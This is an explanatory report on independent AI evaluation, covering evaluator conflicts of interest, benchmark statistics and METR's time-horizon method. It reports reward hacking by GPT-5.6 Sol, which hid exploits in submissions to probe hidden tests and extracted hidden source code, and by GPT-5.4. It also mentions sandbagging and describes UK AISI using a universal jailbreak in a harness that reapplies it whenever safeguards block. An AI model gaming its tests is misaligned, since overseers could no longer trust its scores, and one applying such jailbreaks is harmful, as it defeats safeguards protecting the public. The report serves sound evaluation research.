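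The report on AI research has the opposite problem, because readers know what METR concluded but cannot see all the evidence. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. It also had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said its redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers go faster, which is a legitimate concern for safety as well as for business. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers cannot tell whether they would have interpreted it the same way. The more evidence a developer removes, the more readers have to rely on the evaluator's judgement, and the more the evaluator's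 other ties matter.

The newest terms move away from letting developers veto evaluators' reports. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. The company can make narrow redactions to the team's reports but cannot veto them.

### Who pays

OpenAI offers to pay all of its third-party assessors, either directly or by covering the cost of using its models, though some decline. Payment never depends on the results. OpenAI argues that outside assessment needs stable funding, which is hard to dispute, since building good tests takes years and philanthropists may lose interest.

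A rule against contingent payment prevents a developer from paying only for favorable findings, the crudest form of influence. But the developer can still decide whom to hire next time, so an evaluator that depends on repeat business may soften its findings without being told to, and perhaps without noticing.

METR had not accepted payment from frontier labs for running evaluations as of *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, a post from the account of its founder, Beth Barnes. Its agreement with Anthropic on Mythos 5.1 was also unpaid. Donations fund METR, but it cannot accept any that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. It does accept free model access and tokens, and lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as companies that have provided these for its evaluations, research and engineering. This help can be valuable because long tests of AI agents use a lot of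 computing power.

Refusing fees also makes it harder to hire. Judging AI companies' safety arguments takes people who understand how the companies train models, so METR has to compete with them for staff. An evaluator with less money may end up with weaker staff, who are easier for a developer to mislead, and that would make its financial independence less useful.

SecureBio is paid for some assessments but not others, and tells readers which. Anthropic expects its evaluators to hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Under these expectations, an evaluator could still charge a fee if it could manage without the money.

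### Government institutes

Taxpayers fund UK AISI and CAISI, so a developer cannot threaten their budgets by taking its business elsewhere. Both bodies can also set their own priorities. UK AISI, for example, concentrates on misuse, autonomous systems and effects on society, such as whether models can manipulate people's beliefs. Most assessments before release give little attention to effects on society.

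Publicly funded institutes can still have limited access to models. UK AISI, for example, had only three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. Their agreements with developers also determine what they can publish.

Governments also have their own interests. A government that wants AI companies to invest in its country, or its own companies to stay ahead of foreign ones, may not welcome an unfavourable report. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify and contain than financial ones, which evaluators can manage through disclosure and recusal. Pressure from a minister, for example, is harder for an institute to disclose than its budget.

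### Shared staff and shared funders

The sharpest recent criticism of the nonprofits is Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), which examines the members of the AI Evaluator Forum. He describes billionaires who invest in AI companies and also fund the charities that set up evaluators, with staff moving freely between all three. For example, one METR board member used to be METR's chief operating officer and was a founding adviser at Transluce. The chief executive of Guidelight, another Forum member, once advised OpenAI on policy and ethics.

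Many of the funders belong to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has paid for much of the research on AI safety. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026), published by Axios, reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to the movement. These ties could bias evaluators toward finding danger if they think AI may cause a catastrophe, or toward finding that Anthropic is handling the danger well if their friends and donors own shares in the company.

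To judge whether these ties matter, Bak-Coleman borrows a test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy. METR asks whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would have "materially less trust in the assessment". He suggests imagining the same network of donors and former employees around oil or tobacco companies. The comparison is a good test of how the ties look, which Bak-Coleman says is part of his point. But he shows that the ties exist, not that they have changed any result. A critic could cite METR's harsh review of Anthropic's risk report against him.

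Bak-Coleman's second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), is harder to answer because it concerns the wording of AEF-1. AEF-1's question about employment covers only people who work for the developer and the evaluator at the same time. It misses someone who left the developer last month, recently finished a consulting job there, or has an offer to start next month. The journal PNAS, by comparison, treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

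The gap has affected two METR reports. METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic included an evaluator who was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the answer to the AEF-1 question was "No". Bak-Coleman's source for this is METR's own disclosure section, so METR disclosed more than the checklist required. But disclosure is a limited remedy when the developer has redacted most of the best evidence and readers have to trust the evaluators' judgement. A contributor to METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI among other companies, had recently left OpenAI, and the report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention this.

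Section 2.2 also has a gap, because it bars control by the developer under evaluation but not expressly by a competitor, which might benefit from a bad result. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, an interpretability company, in April 2025, and OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its assessors in November 2026. If Anthropic still holds that stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under AEF-1, but section 2.2 would not bar the arrangement on that basis. Nothing in the companies' announcements indicates that Anthropic controls Goodfire. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology have stricter rules about such ties. They let panel members with a relevant tie to a competing manufacturer join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations the tie affects.

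Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 is too lenient about family and friends, lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and cannot stop developers from using future access as leverage. METR's rule on donations only partly answers the objection about donors, because it covers AI companies' employees and he is mainly worried about the companies' investors.

The Forum could easily close some of these gaps by asking about the past four years instead of the present day and adding a question about job offers. Banning everyone with a recent tie would make qualified assessors much harder to find, because few people outside the developers know how to test a frontier model for sabotage, and many of those who do have worked for a developer. A sensible compromise would be to let people with recent ties advise on an assessment but not decide its conclusions, much as the cardiologists do.

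### Can reputation and numbers make up for this?

Evaluators have a reason to be honest even when their contracts give them little protection. A developer gains credibility from METR's name only while people trust METR, and an evaluator known to have hidden a bad finding would be of little use to anyone. But this incentive depends on others being able to find out what the evaluator did. Confidential contracts and redacted evidence make that difficult, so the incentive is weakest when the public has to rely most on the evaluator's honesty.

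Using several evaluators makes it harder for a developer to steer the overall result. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks companies to use several organisations and let them report where they disagree. It also calls for funding that evaluators can count on even after unflattering findings. More evaluators help less if they share donors, methods and former colleagues, because they may make the same mistakes. They also help less if each covers a different subject, as SecureBio and Irregular did for GPT-6 Astra, because they can't catch each other's errors.

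An evaluator can also refuse to reach a conclusion, as Apollo Research did with Claude Opus 4.6. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* recommends that regulators accept "insufficient evidence" as a valid finding, so that a developer could not pass by withholding information. Refusing takes almost no resources and works even when the evaluator depends on the developer for everything else, as long as the evaluator can publish the refusal.

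### Pooled funding and random assignment

A more thorough reform would stop each developer from choosing and paying its own evaluators. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, published by Tech Policy Press, proposes that frontier developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, with the Frontier Model Forum providing the first money. It argues that philanthropy is too unpredictable and too small to support the field. With a common fund, no single company could punish an evaluator by cancelling its contract. But the Forum's members are the developers themselves, so if it also controlled the grants, evaluators would still have a reason to avoid upsetting the industry.

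The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators. It argues that safety claims rest entirely on tests run by developers or by vendors they select. This is slightly overstated, given the work of UK AISI and CAISI, but it is accurate for most private assessments. A clearinghouse could also assign evaluators to developers, perhaps at random.

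There is good evidence from pollution auditing that changing how auditors are chosen, paid and checked can make their reports more accurate. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the private auditors who measured their pollution. These auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although true emissions were typically higher. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment there, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accuracy. Auditors in this group were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories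 then cut their pollution.

The auditors in Gujarat had far more to gain from pleasing their clients than METR does, since METR takes no fees, so the result is weak evidence about whether AI evaluators distort their findings today. It is more relevant to what could happen if many commercial firms start to compete for developers' business. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of third-party assessment could protect AI companies more than people.

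Random assignment would also be harder to arrange for AI, because it requires several evaluators who can do the same job, and for some tests there may be only one or two. The researchers in Gujarat introduced their reforms as a package, so random assignment alone might have achieved less. Repeating some of the measurements is the easiest reform to copy. A second evaluator could rerun a random sample of the first one's tests on the same checkpoint, which would catch false or careless scores. The reruns would not show whether the first evaluator had drawn the right conclusion about risk from its scores.

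## What does one benchmark score measure?

A benchmark score measures how well one version of a model did on one set of tasks, in one setup. People usually want to know something broader, such as whether the model could help someone break into a company's network. Getting from the score to that answer takes several steps, and any of them can go wrong even when the evaluator is honest and independent.

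### Types of claim

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) sorts the claims that evaluators test into three types. A capability claim is about what a model can do when someone tries hard to get its best performance. A comparison claim is that one model does better than another under equivalent conditions. A safeguard claim is about how well refusals, filters and monitors hold up against a particular kind of attacker. The playbook does not cover claims about misalignment, because researchers have yet to work out how the choice of harness affects them.

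To test a capability claim, the evaluator should use the strongest harness, tools and budget that a capable user could reasonably have. OpenAI asks evaluators to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding agent, because a stripped-down interface may make its models look weak. To compare models, the evaluator should keep the tasks, scoring and budget fixed, and use either one shared harness or a small set chosen in advance. To test safeguards, the evaluator has to leave them on and attack them as hard as the relevant attacker would.

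Suppose an evaluator runs two models on the same 100 hacking tasks in the same simple harness, with their safeguards off, and they score 68% and 59%. The comparison is fair, but the scores are weak evidence of the most either model could do, since a better harness might raise both. They also provide no evidence about the safeguards. Running the same test with the safeguards on would not help much, because a low score could then come from poor hacking or good filters.

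To test GPT-5.5's safeguards, UK AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that works on many different requests. They then used Codex to build a custom harness that kept applying the pattern whenever the safeguards blocked something. If they had only typed in harmful questions one at a time, they could have supported a claim about casual misuse but not about misuse by experts.

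METR built its time horizon measure mainly to compare models. It uses the same tasks, the same scoring and a few standard harnesses for all the models it reports together. When METR enlarged its task suite and changed its testing software in January 2026, it measured 14 models again (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). It also ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and the new software, and two of them, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better with the old software.

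Developers are often less careful when they compare models. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding tasks, OpenAI reported scores on only 477, while Anthropic used all 500 from Claude 4 onwards. Anthropic also changed its own method, averaging Claude Opus 4.5's score over 5 trials and Opus 4.6's over 25 trials with reasoning switched on. A gap of a point or two between such scores is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

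### Sampling error

Suppose again that a model gets 68 out of 100 questions right. With a different 100 questions of the same kind, it would probably have scored a little higher or lower. The standard error measures how large this variation typically is. For a score p on n unrelated questions, it is the square root of p(1 − p)/n:

√(0.68 × 0.32 / 100) ≈ 0.047

A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, so here it runs from about 59% to 77%. If the evaluator repeated the test many times with fresh questions, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's true success rate on questions of this kind. The interval narrows slowly as questions are added. With 400 questions, it would still run from 63% to 73%.

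This calculation assumes that the evaluator cares about questions beyond the ones in the test. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, distinguishes two kinds of accuracy in its report AI 800-3. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in the benchmark. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider pool of similar questions. If a model always gave the same answer to a given question, its benchmark accuracy would have no sampling error, but its generalized accuracy would still be uncertain. Generalized accuracy is almost always more relevant for judging risk, because an attacker is unlikely to need help with the exact questions in a benchmark.

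NIST recommends considering a type of statistical model that estimates how hard each question is and separates this from the randomness in a language model's answers. NIST tested the approach on 22 frontier models and three popular benchmarks, and in many cases the approach measured the uncertainty more precisely than current methods. It works only if the analyst specifies the statistical model correctly.

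A benchmark score also depends partly on chance. Most language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. According to *evalci* (2026), which presents software for analysing evaluations, two runs of one model can differ in score by more than the published scores of two rival models do.

### When is a lead real?

The second model in the hacking example scored 59%, which puts it 9 points behind. If the two models had taken separate tests of 100 questions each, the standard error of the difference would be:

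√(0.68 × 0.32 / 100 + 0.59 × 0.41 / 100) ≈ 0.068

The 95% interval for the lead would then run from −4 to 22 points. The second model could easily be the better one.

Because both models answered the same questions, the evaluator can estimate the uncertainty in the lead more accurately by comparing their answers question by question. Questions that both models got right, or both got wrong, contribute nothing to the lead. Its standard error depends on how many questions only one model got right, and how unevenly those questions were split between the two models. If only the first model was right on b of the n questions and only the second was right on c, the standard error of the lead is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n. The table shows two ways the models could have scored 68 and 59.

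| | Models that mostly agree | Models that often disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 57 | 43 |
| Only the first right | 11 | 25 |
| Only the second right | 2 | 16 |
| Both wrong | 30 | 16 |
| 95% interval for the lead | 2 to 16 points | −3 to 21 points |

The 9-point lead is probably real if the models mostly agree on individual questions, but it may well be noise if they often disagree. The two overall scores don't show how often the models agree, and many system cards provide only those scores. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends that whenever developers compare models, they publish the differences between the models on the same questions, with standard errors. This would take almost no extra work, since anyone who has run the test already has the data.

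### Related questions and repeated attempts

The simple formula also assumes that the questions are unrelated, but benchmarks often contain several questions about the same document, experiment or piece of software. One mistake in interpreting the document may make all of a model's answers about it wrong.

Suppose the 100 questions come in 20 groups of five. If a model always gets a whole group right or a whole group wrong, its 100 answers provide only as much information as 20 independent ones, and the interval around 68% widens to between 48% and 88%. Most cases are less extreme. With groups of size m and a correlation of ρ between answers in the same group, the standard error grows by a factor of about √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). In this example, a correlation of 0.5 gives an interval from 52% to 84%, compared with 59% to 77% when the answers are treated as independent.

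Statisticians call this clustering, and evaluators often ignore it. *evalci* cites Miller's finding that standard errors that allow for clustering can be more than three times as large as the usual ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Messing, which found that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. Correcting for this would make the confidence intervals roughly 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide.

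Eight attempts at one task provide much less information about a model than single attempts at eight different tasks, because they mostly show whether the model can do that particular task. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined METR's data, in which each model attempts each task several times. Models passed all of their attempts at a task or failed all of them in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts had been independent.

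### Do the tasks stand for the ability?

Adding questions to a benchmark does not help if they measure the wrong thing. A test has construct validity if it measures what its users intend it to measure. The idea comes from psychological testing, where researchers wanted to measure things like personality that they could not observe directly. Abilities such as "reasoning" or "hacking" cannot be observed directly either. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) contrasts them with a person's height, which anyone can measure with a ruler.

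*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of construct validity in language model benchmarks, describes several kinds of evidence to look for. They are easier to follow with an example, such as a test of hacking ability:

- Face validity: the tasks look like hacking.
- Content validity: the tasks cover all the important parts of hacking, such as finding a flaw, exploiting it and moving through a network unnoticed.
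- Convergent validity: models that do well on this test also do well on other hacking tests.
- Discriminant validity: the scores do not follow tests of unrelated abilities just as closely. If they did, the test might be measuring how capable the model is in general.
- Criterion validity: the scores agree with some accepted outside measure, such as success in attacking realistic networks.

GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of UK AISI's expert-level hacking tasks but seldom completed the institute's long network intrusion test. The narrow tasks measure useful skills, but not the ability to string dozens of steps together. The 71.4% score is therefore not the chance that GPT-5.5 would succeed in a real attack, and error bars on the score do not account for the difference.

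The tests that are easiest to score often differ most from real work. METR's time-horizon tasks are self-contained and clearly specified so that a computer can score them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole. METR also compares the people it timed to new hires, since they knew little about the task beforehand. A model with an eight-hour time horizon therefore may not be able to do what someone who knows the job well does in a day.

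Evaluators have no settled standard for choosing benchmarks or interpreting the results. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST wrote that consistent practices for making evaluations valid, transparent and reproducible were only beginning to emerge. It asked for comments on its draft guidance, AI 800-2, until March 31, 2026. Princeton researchers point out in their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) that the practices are voluntary.

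### What can spoil a score

A test with well-chosen tasks can still give a misleading score. OpenAI's playbook lists five hazards: contamination, broken tasks, refusals, reward hacking and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance).

Contamination happens when a model has seen the tasks or answers in training, or can look them up during the test. The model can then get credit for remembering or searching. Public benchmarks are the most exposed. One remedy is to keep the tasks secret. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST has started a programme that tests models on data they cannot have seen in advance, beginning with models that handle images as well as text.

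Contamination is hard to prove. About 15% of METR's tasks are public. When METR left these out, Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon fell from about 12 hours to a little over 7, while most other models' hardly changed. The drop could mean that the model was trained on the public tasks, but Anthropic told METR that it wasn't, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Most of the drop came from a few public tasks about optimising AI software, which Opus 4.6 is unusually good at. METR suspects that the result mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

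Broken tasks usually make models look worse than they are. A file may be missing, or the scoring rule may require a detail that isn't in the instructions. If 10 of the 100 questions in the invented test are impossible, a model that scores 68% has solved 76% of the 90 solvable ones. Faults are common even in carefully made tests. For its January 2026 update, METR removed 15 of its original 170 tasks and rewrote 40 others, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or the task was easy to cheat on.

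A model's score depends on how the evaluator counts refusals. Suppose a model gets 68 questions right, gets 20 wrong and refuses 12. It scores 68% if refusals count as failures and 77% if the evaluator leaves them out. If it had answered all 100 questions, it could have scored anywhere from 68% to 80%. A test of safeguards, by contrast, measures the refusals themselves. Evaluators should at least report how many there were, as SecureBio did for GPT-5.5.

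Reward hacking means getting credit through a shortcut instead of doing the intended work. For example, a model asked to write a fast program might find the file with the expected output and copy it. A scorer that checks only the output would give it full marks. Better models are often better at finding such shortcuts. In METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, reward hacking made the main result nearly useless.

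### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR starts with a suite of 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, it pays skilled people to do the task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to a single very slow person than an ordinary average would. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no usable human times and relies on an expert's estimate.

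The model then attempts each task several times, usually six to eight, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. METR fits a curve to the results to predict the chance of success on a task that takes people a time t:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The fit uses the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. When t equals h, the formula gives one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Related tasks each get less weight, so that a large family of them does not dominate the result.

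For example, a curve with a time horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6, close to METR's fit for Claude Opus 4.6, predicts success on about 82% of one-hour tasks, 70% of three-hour tasks and 40% of 24-hour tasks. The 80% time horizon is only about 1 hour and 10 minutes. Despite its 12-hour horizon, such a model is therefore far from reliable on tasks that take a person an afternoon.

METR calculates a 95% interval by randomly resampling its own data many times, first task families, then tasks, then attempts, and fitting the curve again each time. The intervals are wide for the strongest models because METR has few long tasks. Only 31 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just 5 of those. None takes more than 30 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Cotra, who works at METR, did not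 take the 12-hour figure literally. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

When a benchmark lacks long tasks, a better model can get a shorter time horizon. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This hypothetical model was strictly better than the real one, but its time horizon was 9 hours instead of 12. The real model had occasionally failed very easy tasks, which made its fitted curve shallower. A shallower curve falls to a 50% success rate at a longer task length, and METR had no tasks beyond 30 hours to correct it.

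The human times add more uncertainty. METR found that 80% of its experts' estimates were within a factor of four of the true time, so the other 20% were off by more. By a rough calculation, correcting for this noise would reduce Opus 4.6's time horizon by 25 to 40%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that METR's time horizons could also be too low, because METR ignores people who tried a task and failed. Including them raised the horizons by 28 to 47%.

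The same analysis found that the speed of progress is much more certain than the time horizon of any one model. The time it takes for horizons to double changed by less than 10% in every variation tried. This makes sense because an error that affects all models alike doesn't change the trend. The result is more reassuring for forecasters than for anyone deciding whether a particular model is safe to release.

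Equal jumps in task length may not mean equal progress, either. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a more flexible curve and found that tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Current frontier models are well past that range, but a suite with longer tasks might have another range where difficulty barely changes.

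### GPT-5.6 Sol: 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270

In June 2026, METR reported results for GPT-5.6 Sol on the 228 tasks. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests used to grade its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer.

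METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag attempts that may involve cheating, and staff also look for them by hand. Several people then review the flagged attempts. METR still has to decide how to score the attempts in which it finds cheating, and for Sol it tried three ways of doing so.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
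| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | METR gave none |

The same attempts can give very different success rates depending on how cheating is counted. Suppose a model attempts one long task six times, succeeding honestly once, failing honestly twice and cheating three times. Its success rate is 1 in 6 if cheating counts as failure, 1 in 3 if METR drops the attempts that involved cheating, and 4 in 6 if cheating counts as success. If the model cheats in all six attempts, the rate is either zero or 100%, and dropping them leaves no attempts from which to calculate a rate.

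The few long tasks largely determine where the curve falls to 50%. When METR counted cheating as failure, the failures on long tasks brought the curve down to 50% at around 11 hours. When it dropped those attempts, it had no data left for several of the most informative long tasks. The curve was then poorly constrained, and the top of the interval was 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. When METR counted cheating as success, the curve did not reach 50% until 270 hours. That is nine times the length of the longest task in the suite, so the figure is an extrapolation with no data to support it.

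All three methods have drawbacks. Counting cheating as failure makes sense because the model did not do the work. But Sol might have been able to solve some of those tasks honestly without the shortcut, in which case 11.3 hours is too low. Cheating that METR failed to detect would make the figure too high. Dropping the attempts treats Sol as if it cheated at random, but a model is probably more likely to cheat on tasks it finds hard, so the remaining attempts would be skewed toward easier tasks. Counting cheating as success measures how well Sol can get a good score by any means. That may be worth knowing, since finding a flaw in a testing system takes skill, but it is not the ability METR set out to measure.

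METR's standard method is the most sensible of the three, but its interval of 5 to 40 hours understates the uncertainty because it covers only the variation from which tasks and attempts METR happened to have. It leaves out the uncertainty about how to treat cheating, and the estimate of 71 hours lies well outside it. METR did not consider any of the numbers a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities, and relied partly on other evidence for its conclusions about risk. It also noted that the wording of the instructions and harness prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so the same model might have produced a usable result with different wording.

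METR had a milder version of the problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.4. Its results first implied a time horizon of about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours after reviewers found that some of the successes came from reward hacking. The measurement was still usable because both estimates were within the range that METR's tasks could cover.

How much better Sol appears than GPT-5.4 also depends on how METR scores cheating. If METR gives no credit for cheating, the time horizon nearly doubles, from about 6 hours to 11.3. If it gives full credit, the time horizon increases twentyfold, from about 13 hours to more than 270. Someone could therefore use the same attempts to argue either that progress was steady or that it had accelerated sharply.

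METR has since added harder tasks, and it published new results on November 20, 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes these results, and its full title adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some of the new tasks would take people far longer than any in the old suite, and others are more open-ended. In one open-ended task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. A model cannot pass such a task by finding a hidden answer file, but people have to score it, which is slower and leaves more room for disagreement.

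## Can a low score be trusted?

A model that completes a task without cheating can do that task at least some of the time, but a failure shows only that the model failed with the tools, instructions and budget it was given. This difference matters because developers mostly rely on low scores when they argue that a model is safe to release.

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, a new Anthropic model, could not complete UK AISI's Cooling Tower test, a simulated attack on a network with industrial control systems. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* warned that this did not necessarily show the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck on the ordinary IT parts of the simulation. A newer checkpoint of the same model later completed the test in 3 of 10 attempts, according to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability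 advancing?*. The newer checkpoint may have been better, so the first result was not necessarily a testing error. But anyone who had concluded from it that Mythos Preview was incapable of such an attack would soon have been wrong.

### Common reasons for a low score

UK AISI's list of the usual techniques for eliciting a model's best performance includes prompting the model to plan, giving it tools such as a command line or internet access, and choosing the best of several answers. Evaluators can also build a harness for a particular kind of task. All of this takes skill and time, and an evaluator with three days will do less of it than a determined attacker with three months.

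Bugs in the test software can also lower a score. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that a pass rate alone cannot show how much better the model would do with more engineering. UK AISI increasingly reads the transcripts too, because they make it easy to tell a failure caused by a server crash from one where the model could not find a way to do the task.

Refusals are easier to spot, but they can lower a score substantially. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra 60 multiple-choice questions about the hands-on laboratory knowledge someone would need to make a biological weapon. OpenAI's warning threshold is 80%, the score of the experts' most common answers. Astra scored 63.33%, well below that, but it refused so many questions that its score would be 90% if every refusal counted as a correct answer. OpenAI treats the 90% figure as an upper bound.

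### Harness and budget

Most tests of AI agents limit how many tokens a model can use per attempt. An attempt that reaches the limit counts as a failure, even if the model was still making progress. Until late 2025, the limit rarely mattered, because models usually lost track of what they had done or got stuck on a mistake long before they reached it.

This changed with the models released around November 2025. For UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), the institute and Irregular ran some of their private hacking tasks with unusually large token budgets. Recent models made good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as a typical test allows. Models solved about 8% of UK AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have reported those tasks as unsolved.

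Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. UK AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. That increase is about 4.6 doublings, so each one adds about 5.4 points, and another would bring the model to roughly 35%. The pattern must end eventually because no success rate can exceed 100%, but evaluators cannot tell where without testing larger budgets.

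Token budgets also affect scores in UK AISI's cyber ranges, the simulated networks it uses for long attacks such as Cooling Tower. OpenAI cites the institute's finding that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at 100 million, so even the highest scores were lower bounds on capability.

UK AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per task when it estimates time horizons for hacking, so that it can compare new models with old ones. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that the institute cannot calculate a time horizon. The six longest tasks would each take an expert more than eight hours. Even with the limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and when UK AISI removed the limit, it solved the sixth on every attempt too. The institute says that the limit makes its estimates understate what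 models can do, but a reader who saw only the time horizon could easily miss this.

The harness can matter as much as the number of tokens. A model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. On a long task, the record of what it has tried eventually fills the window. Compaction shortens that record, usually by summarizing the important parts, so that the model can continue. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on the company's own cyber ranges when the harness used compaction. An evaluator who left it out would have underestimated the model, however many tokens they allowed.

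The evidence from March covered only hacking, with too few attempts to measure success rates precisely, and UK AISI could not separate the effect of the harness from that of the model. A later UK AISI study, which also covered software engineering, mathematics, academic tasks and healthcare, again found that fixed budgets can understate what agents can do. But larger budgets do not help everywhere. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, every model reached its best score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, within the standard budget. More tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running its code or trying out an exploit.

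The study also found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises steeply with the time a task takes people. An agent needs thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for a one-hour task and billions for a one-week task. These are rough averages, as GPT-5.5's results on the longest hacking tasks show. Still, a fixed token limit mostly cuts off the longest and hardest tasks, which often matter most for risk.

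A flat curve is therefore much better evidence than a single low score. If a model's success rate stopped rising well before the limit, and the transcripts show no bugs or refusals, the model probably cannot do the task with anything like that harness, though evaluators cannot rule out that someone will later build a better one. If the rate was still rising, evaluators should report the score as a lower bound, as OpenAI recommends.

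### What a success costs

Large token budgets are not very expensive. With UK AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, an attempt cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Evaluators spend most of their money running many tasks many times, whereas an attacker may need only one success.

Irregular suggests measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If each attempt costs $10 and one in 20 succeeds, a success costs $200 on average. Many criminals could afford that, even though a 5% success rate looks low in a system card. As the budget per attempt grows, the cost per success usually falls at first, because more attempts succeed. It later rises, because the extra tokens go to attempts that would fail anyway. Evaluators can use the lowest point on this curve to estimate what an efficient attacker would pay per success.

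This calculation leaves out the other consequences of failing. UK AISI's ranges do not penalise a model for setting off security alerts, but in a well-defended network, one clumsy attempt might get the attacker locked out.

### The arithmetic of rare success

An evaluator who has never seen a model succeed may just not have tried often enough. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Suppose a model succeeds 5% of the time and the evaluator makes 60 attempts:

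0.95^60 ≈ 0.046

The evaluator would see no successes about 5% of the time, so 60 failures are just about compatible with a true rate of 5%. Now suppose a user makes 100 attempts with the same model. The chance of at least one success is:

1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 0.994

A reported result of "0 out of 60" can therefore describe a model that would almost certainly succeed for someone who kept trying. After n failures and no successes, the upper 95% confidence limit on the success rate is about 3/n. The table shows the exact limits.

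| Attempts, all failures | Upper 95% limit on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 more attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Almost 100% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 99% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

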